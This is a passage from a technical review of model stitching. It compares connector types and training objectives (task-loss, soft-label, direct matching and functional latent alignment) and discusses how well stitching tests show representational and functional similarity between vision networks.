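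*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* compares a linear connector, an MLP and a connector based on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small low-rank change to otherwise frozen weights. The linear connector and the MLP process each token separately. The LoRA connector adapts the front network's next layer to produce the target representation, so it can also combine information from different tokens. On image classification and segmentation, the MLP generally did best, ahead of the linear connector. The LoRA connector often did worse than the MLP, although the paper describes it as the most expressive of the three.

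The paper suggests that an imperfect match may help, because a connector that reproduced the target representation exactly would leave no room for complementary information from the front network. A simpler possible explanation is that LoRA isn't guaranteed a lower loss than the MLP, because the LoRA family doesn't contain the MLP family, and it may also be harder to train. The MLP's advantage over the linear connector could come from curved encodings or from the MLP doing some of the classification itself. Comparing scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

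### What happens as the map gets deeper

A more direct test is to deepen a nonlinear map step by step and see at what depth it begins to work on untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues did this in causal abstraction, a neighbouring field where researchers test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. In one task, the network completed sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to", where the answer is Ann. The proposed algorithm for this task has an internal variable that records the order of the names.

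To test it, they run the network on two sentences and use an alignment map to transform the activations into new coordinates. They replace the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable in one sentence with those from the other, transform the result back, and let the network finish. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction. Like a connector, the alignment map sits between frozen layers and is trained by gradient descent to make the network give the desired outputs.

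Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm fits any network that solves the same task. The proof requires a few other conditions, chiefly that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, at each layer, every possible output has some activation that produces it. They call the result a form of extreme overfitting, because the map may depend on every detail of the network and its activations. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but does not guarantee that training will find it.

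In practice, training often found a very good map. The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and tested orthogonal maps and invertible nonlinear networks of one, two, four and eight layers. For the largest model, the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, including before it began, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The four-layer map did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in the model's training. The orthogonal map's score roughly followed the model's own ability, and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. The deeper maps also worked on the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

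On a simpler task, in which a small network compared pairs of inputs, the score also rose with the number of hidden units in a one-layer map. The most complex map on this task scored over 80% on a network with random weights. But one proposed algorithm, which copies the first input and works from the copy, scored around 50% even with the nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to insufficient capacity, since the network's activations seem to contain that input.

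These results suggest that making a connector invertible would not be enough to prevent it from doing the task. An invertible connector can't exactly reproduce the class-average connector, which sends many inputs to the same vector, but Sutter and colleagues' maps were all invertible and still fitted untrained networks. The comparison with stitching is only indirect, because an alignment map works within a single network and transforms the activations back before the network continues, whereas a connector joins two networks and needs no inverse.

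Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for how much capacity to allow. They see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity once maps are no longer restricted to linear ones. The orthogonal map's score closely matched the model's ability, but they don't take this as proof that the model encodes the variable linearly. They note that this map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

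One of their tests did show a limit of the powerful maps, which scored poorly on sentences with names not used in training, although the same kind of map had worked on new sentences with familiar names. A similar test for stitching could fit the connector on eight classes and test it on the other two. The class-average connector would fail because it has no vectors for the missing classes, and there would be no reason to expect an affine connector that had only routed eight clusters to put the other two in the right place. Success on the unseen classes would be much better evidence of compatibility than success on new images of familiar ones. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the eight classes might not vary in all the directions that the receiver needs to recognise the other two.

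## What each training objective rewards

Within the chosen connector family, the training objective determines which map counts as the best fit. Most experiments use task-loss matching, soft-label matching or direct matching. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) introduced an alternative, functional latent alignment (FuLA), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment* because they considered the older objectives unreliable.

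### The four formulas

As before, $r$ stands for the front network's early layers, $t$ for the second network's early layers, $h$ for the receiver and $s$ for the connector. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over inputs $x$ with labels $y$. The cross-entropy between target probabilities $p$ and predicted probabilities $q$ is $\mathrm{CE}(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$. For a true label, $p$ gives the correct class a probability of 1.

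Task-loss matching compares the stitched network's output with the true label:

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \ \mathbb{E}\, \mathrm{CE}\bigl(y,\ h(s(r(x)))\bigr).$$

Soft-label matching replaces the label with the output of the intact second network:

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \ \mathbb{E}\, \mathrm{CE}\bigl(h(t(x)),\ h(s(r(x)))\bigr).$$

Direct matching compares activations at the cut:

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \ \mathbb{E}\, \lVert s(r(x)) - t(x) \rVert^2 .$$

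FuLA also compares activations further along the receiver. Let $h_l$ be the first $l$ layers of the receiver, with $h_0$ leaving its input unchanged, and let $m$ be the number of layers from the cut to the penultimate layer. The objective is

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \ \mathbb{E} \sum_{l=0}^{m} C_l\, \frac{\lVert h_l(s(r(x))) - h_l(t(x)) \rVert}{\lVert h_l(t(x)) \rVert},$$

where the weights $C_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. The division corrects for differences in the size of activations at different depths. Athanasiadis and colleagues leave out the output layer so that the connector can't exploit irregularities in the receiver's decision boundary.

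| Objective | Uses true labels | Uses the receiver | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | yes | yes | no |
| Soft-label matching | no | yes | no |
| Direct matching | no | no | yes |
| FuLA | no | yes | no |

Direct matching has a closed-form solution for linear, affine, orthogonal and low-rank connectors, but not for multilayer perceptrons, and only when the objective is the squared distance. Balogh and Jelasity define direct matching with the unsquared distance, which gives less weight to large errors, but compute the connector with the pseudoinverse, which minimises the squared distance. Soft-label matching needs no labelled data, although the second network was usually trained on it.

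### One connector, two scores

A connector can be trained on one objective and evaluated with a different measure. After direct matching, one can measure how much of the target's variance the connector reproduces (R²), or pass its output to the receiver and measure accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity do both, and treat the remaining distance as a structural measure and the accuracy as a functional one.

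The same connector can do well on one of the two scores and badly on the other. Suppose the target representation has two independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero, $u$ with variance 100 and $v$ with variance 1. The class label is the sign of $v$. The receiver's logit, the number it converts into the probability of the positive class, is $v$, so $u$ has no effect on the output.

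If the source contains only $u$, a connector trained by direct matching outputs $(u, 0)$. The squared error is 1 out of a total variance of 101, so R² is 0.99. But the logit is always zero, so the stitched network's accuracy is 50%. If the source contains only $v$, the connector outputs $(0, v)$. R² falls to 0.01, but accuracy rises to 100%.

Changing the objective would not help the first source, because $u$ contains no information about the label. In this part of the example, whether the representations count as compatible depends only on the score.

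### When the perfect connector is not the best one

In self-stitching, where both halves come from the same network, the identity map is a perfect connector. The table compares it with two other connectors in the same example, one that multiplies $v$ by 10 and one that sets $u$ to zero. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the connector's output with the target.

| Connector output | R² | CKA | Cross-entropy, true labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels | Accuracy |
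|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(u, v)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 100% |
| $(u, 10v)$ | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.065 | 1.99 | 100% |
| $(0, v)$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 100% |

Multiplying $v$ by 10 makes the network more confident in answers that are already correct, which lowers the cross-entropy with the true labels. Any larger factor lowers it further, so task-loss matching moves away from the identity and has no best connector in this example.

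The identity connector already minimizes the soft-label matching loss, since the stitched network reproduces the second network's probabilities exactly. The connector that drops $u$ has the same loss, because soft-label matching preserves only what affects the output. Direct matching gives that connector a higher loss than the identity, because any change to $u$ or $v$ increases its loss. FuLA is the same as direct matching here, apart from the scaling, because the cut is already at the penultimate layer.

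One might expect a fully trained network to have no such room for improvement, but ordinary training can leave some. Many experimenters use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Let $W$ be the weights of the final linear layer, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $G$ the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $W$. Training settles where the two balance, at $G = -\lambda W$. If we now insert a connector $M$ before this layer and start it at the identity, the gradient with respect to $M$ is

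$$W^{\mathsf T} G = -\lambda\, W^{\mathsf T} W .$$

The cross-entropy isn't zero, so task-loss matching on the same images can lower it by stretching the directions that the final layer uses. Weight decay prevented this stretching in the network, but nothing prevents it in an unpenalised connector.

### How the objectives are related

When a connector is already close to the target, soft-label matching is approximately a weighted form of direct matching. Let $\delta = s(r(x)) - t(x)$ be the error at the cut for one input, $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the receiver's logits with respect to its input, and $p$ the second network's probabilities. The logits change by about $J\delta$. The loss relative to a perfect match is then approximately

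$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\mathsf T} J^{\mathsf T} \bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\mathsf T}\bigr) J\, \delta}_{\text{soft-label matching}} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \underbrace{\delta^{\mathsf T} \delta}_{\text{direct matching}} .$$

Direct matching weights errors of the same size equally in every direction. Soft-label matching weights an error by its effect on the output, so in the example an error in $u$ adds nothing to the loss.

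Task-loss matching has the same quadratic term plus a linear one, $(p - y)^{\mathsf T} J \delta$, where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Even at a perfect match, the linear term rewards a deviation from the target representation wherever the second network is wrong or less than fully confident.

Csiszárik and colleagues tried to improve direct matching by weighting its errors in Tiny-10. Four variants took their weights from the gradients of the second network's outputs with respect to its activations, but none gave a consistent improvement. Each variant weighted activations separately, so it couldn't account for the combinations of activations that the second network uses. One variant used the gradient of the summed output probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

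Giving more weight to large target activations worked significantly better than the unweighted fit. A likely reason is that the network was cut just before a ReLU. If the target is −3 and the connector outputs −1, direct matching gives a squared error of 4, but the ReLU turns both values into zero.

FuLA's loss uses the receiver's inner layers but not its output. Suppose the receiver computes $v$ in an inner layer and then computes the output. A connector that drops $v$ has an average relative error of 0.19 at the cut and 1 at the inner layer, which gives a loss of 0.60 with equal weights. A connector that drops $u$ has errors of 0.94 and 0, which give a loss of 0.47. FuLA therefore favors the connector that keeps $v$, while direct matching favors the one that keeps $u$. FuLA would also favor keeping $u$ if the cut had more than about 57% of the total weight.

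Athanasiadis and colleagues justify including the inner layers with a similar case, in which several connectors are equally far from the target at the cut, so direct matching can't distinguish them. Objectives based on the output rule out connectors that lead to wrong answers, but they can't distinguish a connector that reproduces the second network's intermediate steps from one that reaches the same answers by another route, whereas FuLA can. Whether this distinction matters depends on what one means by compatibility, since an experimenter who cares only about the answers has no reason to prefer the first connector.

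### Direct and soft-label matching in trained networks

In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues compared the closed-form least-squares connector with one trained by soft-label matching, using pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights and orders of training images. On ResNet-20, the connector trained by soft-label matching had nearly perfect relative accuracy at most cuts. Its worst result was about 80%, after the first convolutional layer. The least-squares connector did significantly worse, and its accuracy collapsed at several layers, but it still worked fairly well in the middle of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of Tiny-10.

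Soft-label matching began at the least-squares solution and trained for 30 more passes through the data, so a closer match in outputs was expected on the training images. The collapses are more informative because a good affine connector existed at those layers, but it was not the one closest to the target representation.

Relative accuracy can hide such differences. The third architecture, Inception V1, predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces in the CelebA collection. When the front network was instead trained to classify ImageNet photographs, relative accuracy at one late cut was 93.5% with direct matching and 98.4% with soft-label matching. Always guessing the more common answer gives a relative accuracy of 87.6%, so direct matching recovered 47% of the intact network's gain over guessing, and soft-label matching recovered 87%.

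Csiszárik and colleagues also found that CKA declined as soft-label matching improved the stitched network at the third layer of Tiny-10, although it varied widely between runs. Unlike the fall in R² described earlier, this decline was not inevitable, because the least-squares connector doesn't generally maximise CKA.

The self-stitching experiment that pushed CKA below 0.7 while barely reducing accuracy used a ResNet-20 of three times the usual width and added CKA to the cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.1. Two passes through the data were enough. Connectors between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92 with their targets, so by this measure the network had become less similar to itself than to a different network. In the table for $u$ and $v$, multiplying $v$ by 10 reduces CKA to 0.71 without changing any answer, which suggests how this can happen.

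The experiment proves that connectors with low CKA and high accuracy exist near the identity. It doesn't show that ordinary task-loss training finds them, because the objective here rewarded low CKA. However, Balogh and Jelasity found that task-loss matching without that reward moved some connectors away from the identity, so that they produced out-of-distribution activations.

### Errors that grow after the cut

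Direct matching has a further weakness at early cuts, where the many frozen layers that follow can magnify a small error. If each of 22 layers enlarged an error by 20%, the error would end up about 55 times its original size.

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* measured this in two large 24-layer vision transformers, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and SigLIP2 (trained on images and text), using a two-layer perceptron as the connector. Direct matching reduced the average distance at the cut to the order of 0.001, but the distance between the final features was much larger, especially after early cuts.

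The paper's remedy is to match the final features instead:

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \ \mathbb{E}\, \lVert h(s(r(x))) - h(t(x)) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $h$ now ends at the final features, before any classifier. Apart from the scaling and the square, this is FuLA with all the weight on its last term. It reduced the final distance considerably at early cuts. The distance at the cut also stayed about as low as with direct matching, although the objective didn't ask for this. When the paper trained a linear classifier on the resulting features, final feature matching gave higher accuracy than direct matching at all tested cuts.

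On fMoW, a satellite image classification task, task-loss matching did worst at early cuts. With DINOv2 as the front network and a cut after layer 2, accuracy was 25.1% with task-loss matching, 49.4% with direct matching and 51.4% with final feature matching. Linear classifiers on the intact networks reached 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2. At late cuts, task-loss matching was better than direct matching, as in most earlier work.

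The low accuracy is probably due more to poor optimisation than to the objective itself. Task-loss matching could have found the same connector as direct matching, which gave almost twice the accuracy. The paper suggests that the training signal becomes too weak or distorted as it passes back through so many frozen layers to a randomly initialised connector. Giving the connector a better initialisation removed most of the problem.

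### True labels or soft labels

Csiszárik and colleagues tried true and soft labels and found that the results were very highly correlated and led to the same main conclusions. Athanasiadis and colleagues object that the two objectives can behave differently in important settings, and so treat them separately.

The training objectives give different results when connectors are fitted on only some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then tested on all ten. With two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, soft-label matching did about as well as direct matching and FuLA once the connector was fitted on more than one class. Task-loss matching was consistently worse. With a single class, FuLA did best.

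This is probably because a true label contains no information about the other classes. If the connector is trained only on aeroplanes, it can bring the task loss close to zero by making the receiver output "aeroplane" for every input. The soft label for one aeroplane photograph might give 3% to "bird", and the soft label for another might give 2% to "ship". The connector has to reproduce these small differences, so it must preserve some information about classes missing from the data.

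Soft labels did not fully prevent overfitting. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that when the front network had learned ten ImageNet classes instead, both output-based objectives overfitted to the available classes more than direct matching and FuLA did.

The two findings are compatible. In 2021 the connectors saw all the classes, and the second network had already learned from the same training images. A network usually gives the correct class of its training images a probability close to 1, which makes its soft labels almost the same as the true labels. They differ more when the second network is uncertain or wrong. Soft-label matching then rewards the connector for copying the second network's mistakes, while task-loss matching rewards it for correcting them. Copying the mistakes is arguably better when the question is whether one representation can stand in for another.

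Even with confident networks, the ideal connector for soft labels differs from the ideal one for true labels. If a soft label gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99, the best logit for that class is $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, and a larger one increases the loss. With a true label, a larger logit for the correct class always reduces the loss. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on which class has the highest probability. A high correlation between accuracies therefore doesn't imply that the two objectives produce similar connectors.

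### What a high R² guarantees

Almudévar and Ortega argue that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. They found that a high R² makes a relative accuracy above 0.95 likely but isn't needed for it. This held for orthogonal maps, orthogonal maps with a scale factor, and affine maps.

The source that contains only $v$ is an example of high accuracy with a low R². The proof of the other half of the claim covers only an exact match, where R² is 1. The receiver then gets its normal input, so its accuracy can't change. The source that contains only $u$ doesn't contradict this, even though its accuracy is 50%, because its R² is 0.99.

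For an R² below 1, any guarantee depends on how sensitive the receiver is. Suppose that a change of size 1 in the receiver's input can change its logits by at most $K$, and let $V$ be the total variance of the target representation. Then, for a connector that scores $R^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\, \lVert \text{error in the logits} \rVert^2 \ \le\ K^2\, (1 - R^2)\, V .$$

In the example, $K$ is 1 and $V$ is 101, so an R² of 0.99 allows an average squared error of 1 in the logit. This equals the logit's variance, so a connector could lose the logit entirely and still reach that R². If $u$ had a variance of 10,000, R² would be 0.9999 and accuracy would still be 50%. No fixed R² threshold below 1 therefore guarantees that accuracy is preserved for every pair of networks.

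Trained classifiers evidently behave better than this example. In their later layers, the differences between classes usually account for much of the variance, so a connector can't reach a high R² without reproducing most of them. Almudévar and Ortega's result is therefore an empirical pattern in the networks they tested, and it might not hold for a network in which low-variance directions matter a lot.

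Some of the evidence near R² = 1 is also trivial. The published counts match a full grid that pairs every network with itself as well as with the others. If the study used that grid, 2,949 of the 12,459 pairs join layers of the same network, and 353 of those join a layer to itself. For these 353 pairs, R² is 1 by definition and high relative accuracy is expected.

Almudévar and Ortega also compute the two scores with different connectors. R² comes from a map fitted directly to the target activations, and accuracy comes from one trained on the classification loss. Their result concerns whether some good connector exists for a pair with a high R². It doesn't show that the directly fitted connector would be accurate, and the accuracy of that kind of connector collapsed at several layers of ResNet-20.

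How much of the representation the receiver needs depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega measured relative accuracy for the same frozen early layers on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and on 20 broader groups, for which they trained new linear classifiers. Relative accuracy was higher on the broader groups, with rare exceptions among very similar pairs that they attribute to noise in the fitting. Similarly, if the task in the example also required the sign of $u$, a source containing only $v$ would be right half the time instead of always, although its R² would still be 0.01.

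## Tests of the objectives against known answers

The objectives can give different results for the same pair of networks, so researchers have looked for pairs with a known answer. In self-stitching, each layer should match itself best. When two networks have the same architecture but were trained from different random weights, each layer should also match its counterpart. Task-loss matching often fails both tests, and researchers disagree about whether the objective or the tests are at fault.

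### Late layers in place of early ones

Early stitching experiments mostly joined layers at the same depth. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained sixteen small residual networks of ten to eighteen layers on CIFAR-10. For all 256 ordered pairs, they used task-loss matching to join every residual block of the first network to every block of the second, regardless of depth.

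They expected each layer to match only a few layers at a similar depth. Instead, accuracy was close to 90% whenever the source layer was at least as deep as the target layer, relative to the length of each network. If the source is layer $i$ of $I$ and the target is layer $j$ of $J$, the condition is

$$\frac{i}{I} \ge \frac{j}{J} .$$

The last block of one network could therefore replace the first block of another, so that the image passed through almost two complete networks, but the first block could not replace the last. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 showed the same pattern.

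When one of the two networks was untrained, accuracy was low for most combinations. The exceptions were cuts near the start of both networks when the front network was untrained, and cuts near the end when the receiver was untrained. As in the earlier experiments with untrained networks, this control can't rule out that the connector routes classes that a trained front network has already separated.

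Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may retain more information about the image than most researchers assume, or at least retain the class information, which is all the connector has to pass on. Alternatively, the connector may be "hacking" the receiver with activations that differ from its normal input but still lead to the right answer. Both could be true, since a connector can pass on class information through unusual activations.

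To test the hacking explanation, they measured the squared error between the connector's output and the target representation. They expected it to be many orders of magnitude larger than for a connector trained by direct matching. In three of four sets of comparisons, the average error was only 1.7 to 2.8 times as large, but in the fourth it was about 1,000 times as large, so they left the question open. The connectors trained by direct matching did not reach high accuracy, even though they were trained for thirty passes through the data and the task-loss connectors for only four.

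### Finding the right layer

Balogh and Jelasity based a test on the anomaly. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, with average accuracies of 93.6% and 88.9%. They compared the ResNets' eight residual blocks with one another, and did the same for the transformers' twelve blocks. For each block, they recorded whether the most similar block was the correct one.

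They used affine connectors and scored direct matching both by the accuracy of the stitched network and by the remaining distance to the target activations. The table shows how often each method found the correct block.

| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, ViT-Ti | Counterpart, ResNet-18 | Counterpart, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.33% | 12.5% | 8.33% |
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
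| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

For the transformers, task-loss matching found the counterpart in 54 of 540 cases, and direct matching scored by accuracy found it in 64. Guessing would find it in about 45.

The perfect scores in the self test are weak evidence for direct matching. The affine family contains the identity map, which has a distance of zero, so no other layer can be closer. When accuracy is the score, the identity map gives the intact network's accuracy, and another layer would score higher only if its connector improved on that. CKA also passes by construction, because it always gives two identical representations its highest value.

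Task-loss matching has no such guarantee, because training can move the connector away from the identity. Balogh and Jelasity started every task-loss connector from the direct-matching solution, so the self-stitched connectors began as perfect matches. The failures must therefore have come from the training that followed.

However, the test records only which layer ranked first, not by how much. In the ResNet-18 results that Balogh and Jelasity publish in full, every block had a relative accuracy of 1.00 with itself. But the last block also had 1.00 with every other target block, and no source block scored below 0.97 when the target was the first block, so differences in the third decimal place decide which layer counts as most similar. The 63.75% thus reflects many near-ties, and the correct match still scored very high.

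In the test on retrained ResNets, the choice of score matters almost as much as the objective. Switching from task-loss training to direct matching, while still scoring by accuracy, raised the success rate by 31 percentage points. Scoring the same direct-matching connectors by distance raised it by another 26. Even with direct matching, a block other than the counterpart gave the highest accuracy in a third of cases, so task-loss training can't be the only reason accuracy fails to identify counterparts.

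### Detecting out-of-distribution activations

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss matching produced out-of-distribution activations, meaning connector outputs unlike anything the receiver gets from its own early layers. To check, they trained a detector for each layer. They first trained each detector to classify CIFAR-10 images from the layer's normal activations, then to separate those activations from the ones the same layer produced for a large collection of unrelated images.

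The detector assigns each activation $a$ an energy,

$$E(a) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(a)},$$

where $z_k(a)$ is the detector's logit for class $k$. If one logit is 25 and the other nine are zero, the energy is about −25. If all ten are zero, it is about −2.3. The second round of training penalised energies above −25 for normal activations and below −7 for unrelated images.

They summarised the result with the AUROC, the probability that a random connector output has a higher energy than a random normal activation. An AUROC of 0.5 means the energies don't distinguish the two groups, and 1 means they separate them completely. The table gives some results for task-loss matching within ResNet-18.

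| Source block | Target block | Relative accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

The connector from the last block to the first gave perfect relative accuracy, but the detector could always recognise its activations as abnormal. This supports the hacking explanation much more strongly than the squared distances did. Task-loss matching produced mostly abnormal activations even when it joined block 6 to itself and started from the identity map. In both architectures, most connectors between distant layers behaved this way.

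With direct matching, accuracy was high where the activations were in-distribution and low where they were out-of-distribution. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that task-loss matching fails the layer tests because of out-of-distribution activations.

They also ruled out changes in activation grid size as the cause. In ResNet-18, the AUROC for the first target block rose from 0.53 with the second block as source to 1.00 with the third, where the grid also changes size. But a ResNet with a constant grid size showed the same combination of high accuracy and abnormal activations between distant layers, as did the transformers, whose blocks all have the same size.

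Out-of-distribution activations don't explain every near-tie. Block 5 could replace block 4 with almost no loss of accuracy, and its AUROC was 0.51. Neighbouring blocks in a residual network add their changes to the same running representation, which may be why one can sometimes replace another. The connector from block 1 to block 8 shows that abnormal activations don't ensure success either.

The AUROC of 0.10 for blocks 8 and 7 means that the connector's outputs usually had lower energy than normal activations, so the detector scored them as more typical than the real ones. The two are still easy to tell apart. The energy is probably lower because task-loss matching exaggerates the evidence for the correct class. An AUROC near 0.5 would show only that the energies are similar, since activations can differ in ways that don't affect the energy.

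Balogh and Jelasity concede that task-loss matching can still provide evidence that two representations are *not* functionally similar. Any connector in the family that leads to correct answers counts as a success, however unusual the activations it produces. If training still finds none, as between blocks 1 and 8, the family probably contains no connector that works. This argument holds only if training fits the connector well, which task-loss matching failed to do at an early cut in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*.

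### Sensitivity and specificity

A good similarity measure should also respond to changes that matter for the task and ignore those that don't. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with a procedure that Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed in 2021. The procedure uses the accuracy of a linear probe as the standard.

The sensitivity test removes more and more directions from the representation at one layer, until only one is left. The measure should report a large difference when probe accuracy has fallen a lot. The specificity test uses representations of all blocks from several retrained networks. The measure should follow differences in probe accuracy between blocks and ignore differences that come only from the random starting weights.

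In both tests, let $F$ be probe accuracy, $A$ the representation with the highest probe accuracy and $d$ the dissimilarity that the measure reports. Balogh and Jelasity computed the rank correlation between

$$|F(A) - F(B)| \quad \text{and} \quad d(A, B)$$

over all the other representations $B$. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two quantities put the representations in the same order. The table gives Spearman's version for direct matching (DM) and CKA. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

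| Networks | Sensitivity: DM by accuracy | DM by distance | CKA | Specificity: DM by accuracy | DM by distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Ti | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SVHN, ViT-Ti | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.14 | 0.95 |
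| ImageNet, ViT-Ti | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

(The sensitivity averages for accuracy-scored direct matching and CKA on the SVHN ResNets are doubtful. For one block, the published values repeat those of a different experiment, down to the p-values, which is probably a copying error.)

Accuracy-scored direct matching did well on all the tests. Distance-scored direct matching was much better at finding counterparts but failed the specificity test on the ImageNet ResNets, where its correlation was not statistically different from zero. On the same networks, its sensitivity was between 0.83 and 0.98 at three blocks but only 0.26 at the last. This may be because the distance, like the Procrustes distance, depends on the size of the activations.

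These correlations don't show which objective is better, because Balogh and Jelasity did not include task-loss matching in this comparison. The standard also favours certain measures, because probe accuracy usually rises with depth. A measure can therefore do well in the specificity test just by giving larger differences for blocks further from the end of the network.

On ImageNet, they also unexpectedly found that late blocks of the same network had very low similarity to one another, especially in the transformer. They suggest that the task may be too hard for such a small model, which could make its late representations brittle, or that matching may collapse representations with few effective dimensions. They could not explain why direct matching still passed the correlation tests.

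### Pairs that should not match

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the objectives on networks that solve a task in different ways. Their 2025 paper on FuLA used adversarially trained networks, networks that rely on shortcuts, and connections between distant layers. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, the same three researchers compare all four objectives on the first two kinds of network and conclude that the problem isn't specific to task-loss matching.

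The shortcut experiment used CIFAR-10 images with added pixels whose colour revealed the class. A network trained on these images did barely better than chance on ordinary ones, so it had evidently learned to rely on the pixels. Its early layers were then stitched to a receiver trained on ordinary images, and the connector was fitted and tested on images with the pixels.

As their score, they used agreement with the intact second network. If that network gives the class probabilities $g$ for an image and the stitched network gives $q$, the agreement is

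$$\frac{g^{\mathsf T} q}{\max(g^{\mathsf T} g,\ q^{\mathsf T} q)} .$$

Agreement is 1 if the probabilities are identical, and close to 0 if the two networks confidently choose different classes. All four objectives gave high agreement at deep cuts, although one network read the pixels and the other recognised objects. Direct matching therefore did not prevent a misleading result at these cuts.

The connectors also picked up shortcuts that neither network had learned. The researchers trained the front network on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, both without added pixels. They then fitted connectors on CIFAR-10 images with added pixels that revealed the class, and swapped the pixel patterns between classes. Agreement dropped with every objective, which shows that the connectors used the pixels. It dropped most when the pixels were easiest to detect.

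To fix this, they change the images used to fit the connector. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it into an image $x'$ that gives almost the same front-network activations as $x$. They then fit the connector so that the stitched network responds to $x'$ as the intact second network does. The connector's input hardly changes, since $r(x') \approx r(x)$, but its target is now $t(x')$ or the second network's response to $x'$. The connector still works on ordinary images if the second network also responds similarly to $x'$ and $x$. But if the second network relies on features that don't affect the front network's activations, the connector learns the wrong associations.

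With these images, agreement for the shortcut network fell quickly to chance as the cut moved deeper. It fell less for a network trained without labels, less still for a retrained copy, and least for the network itself. Task-loss matching changed little, because it uses the true label and never runs the second network's early layers. The other three objectives relied far less on unfamiliar pixels, and in many cases hardly at all.

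The adversarial experiment used networks trained on an equal mixture of ordinary images and adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity had reported in 2023 that such robust networks are functionally similar to ordinary ones. Standard stitching with direct matching or FuLA gave the same result on both ordinary and adversarial images. Soft-label matching failed when the receiver was an ordinary network and the connector was fitted on adversarial examples. With the synthetic images, robust networks were more similar to each other than they were to ordinary networks, or than ordinary networks were to each other.

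In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, FuLA generally gave higher agreement than direct matching. Soft-label matching gave the highest agreement for transformers, but it relied more on unfamiliar pixels. It also failed a self-stitching test on a larger transformer, where it did not recover the identity map. The paper does not name a best objective.

The synthetic images make the test much stricter, since two networks must now be insensitive to the same changes to an image, including changes that turn it into near-noise. An experimenter who only cares about compatibility on real photographs may reasonably find this too strict. The researchers acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check their conclusions against.

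### Must the best match be the corresponding layer?

Balogh and Jelasity regard the self test as a bare minimum for any measure of similarity. Early layers of a classifier tend to detect general features, while late layers group images by class. A score that doesn't distinguish the first block from the last misses this difference. The detectors also show that the connector between these two blocks doesn't reproduce the receiver's normal input.

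Athanasiadis and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their 2025 cross-layer experiment, in which they joined each of nine cuts in one ResNet-18 to each of nine cuts in another. They consider the high similarity between distant layers real rather than an artefact, because stitching measures compatibility in only one direction. A late layer may be able to replace an early one even when the reverse is impossible. When they averaged the scores from both directions, the corresponding layers stood out again.

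The ResNet-18 results of Balogh and Jelasity fit this view. Task-loss matching had a relative accuracy of 1.00 from block 8 to block 1 and 0.40 from block 1 to block 8, so the average is 0.70. Averaging all their scores this way makes every block match itself best, apart from a tie between blocks 7 and 8 at two decimal places. Taking the lower of the two scores, as Almudévar and Ortega do, gives the same result and lowers the score for blocks 1 and 8 to 0.40. Much of the failure in the self test therefore comes from using a one-way score to judge two-way compatibility.

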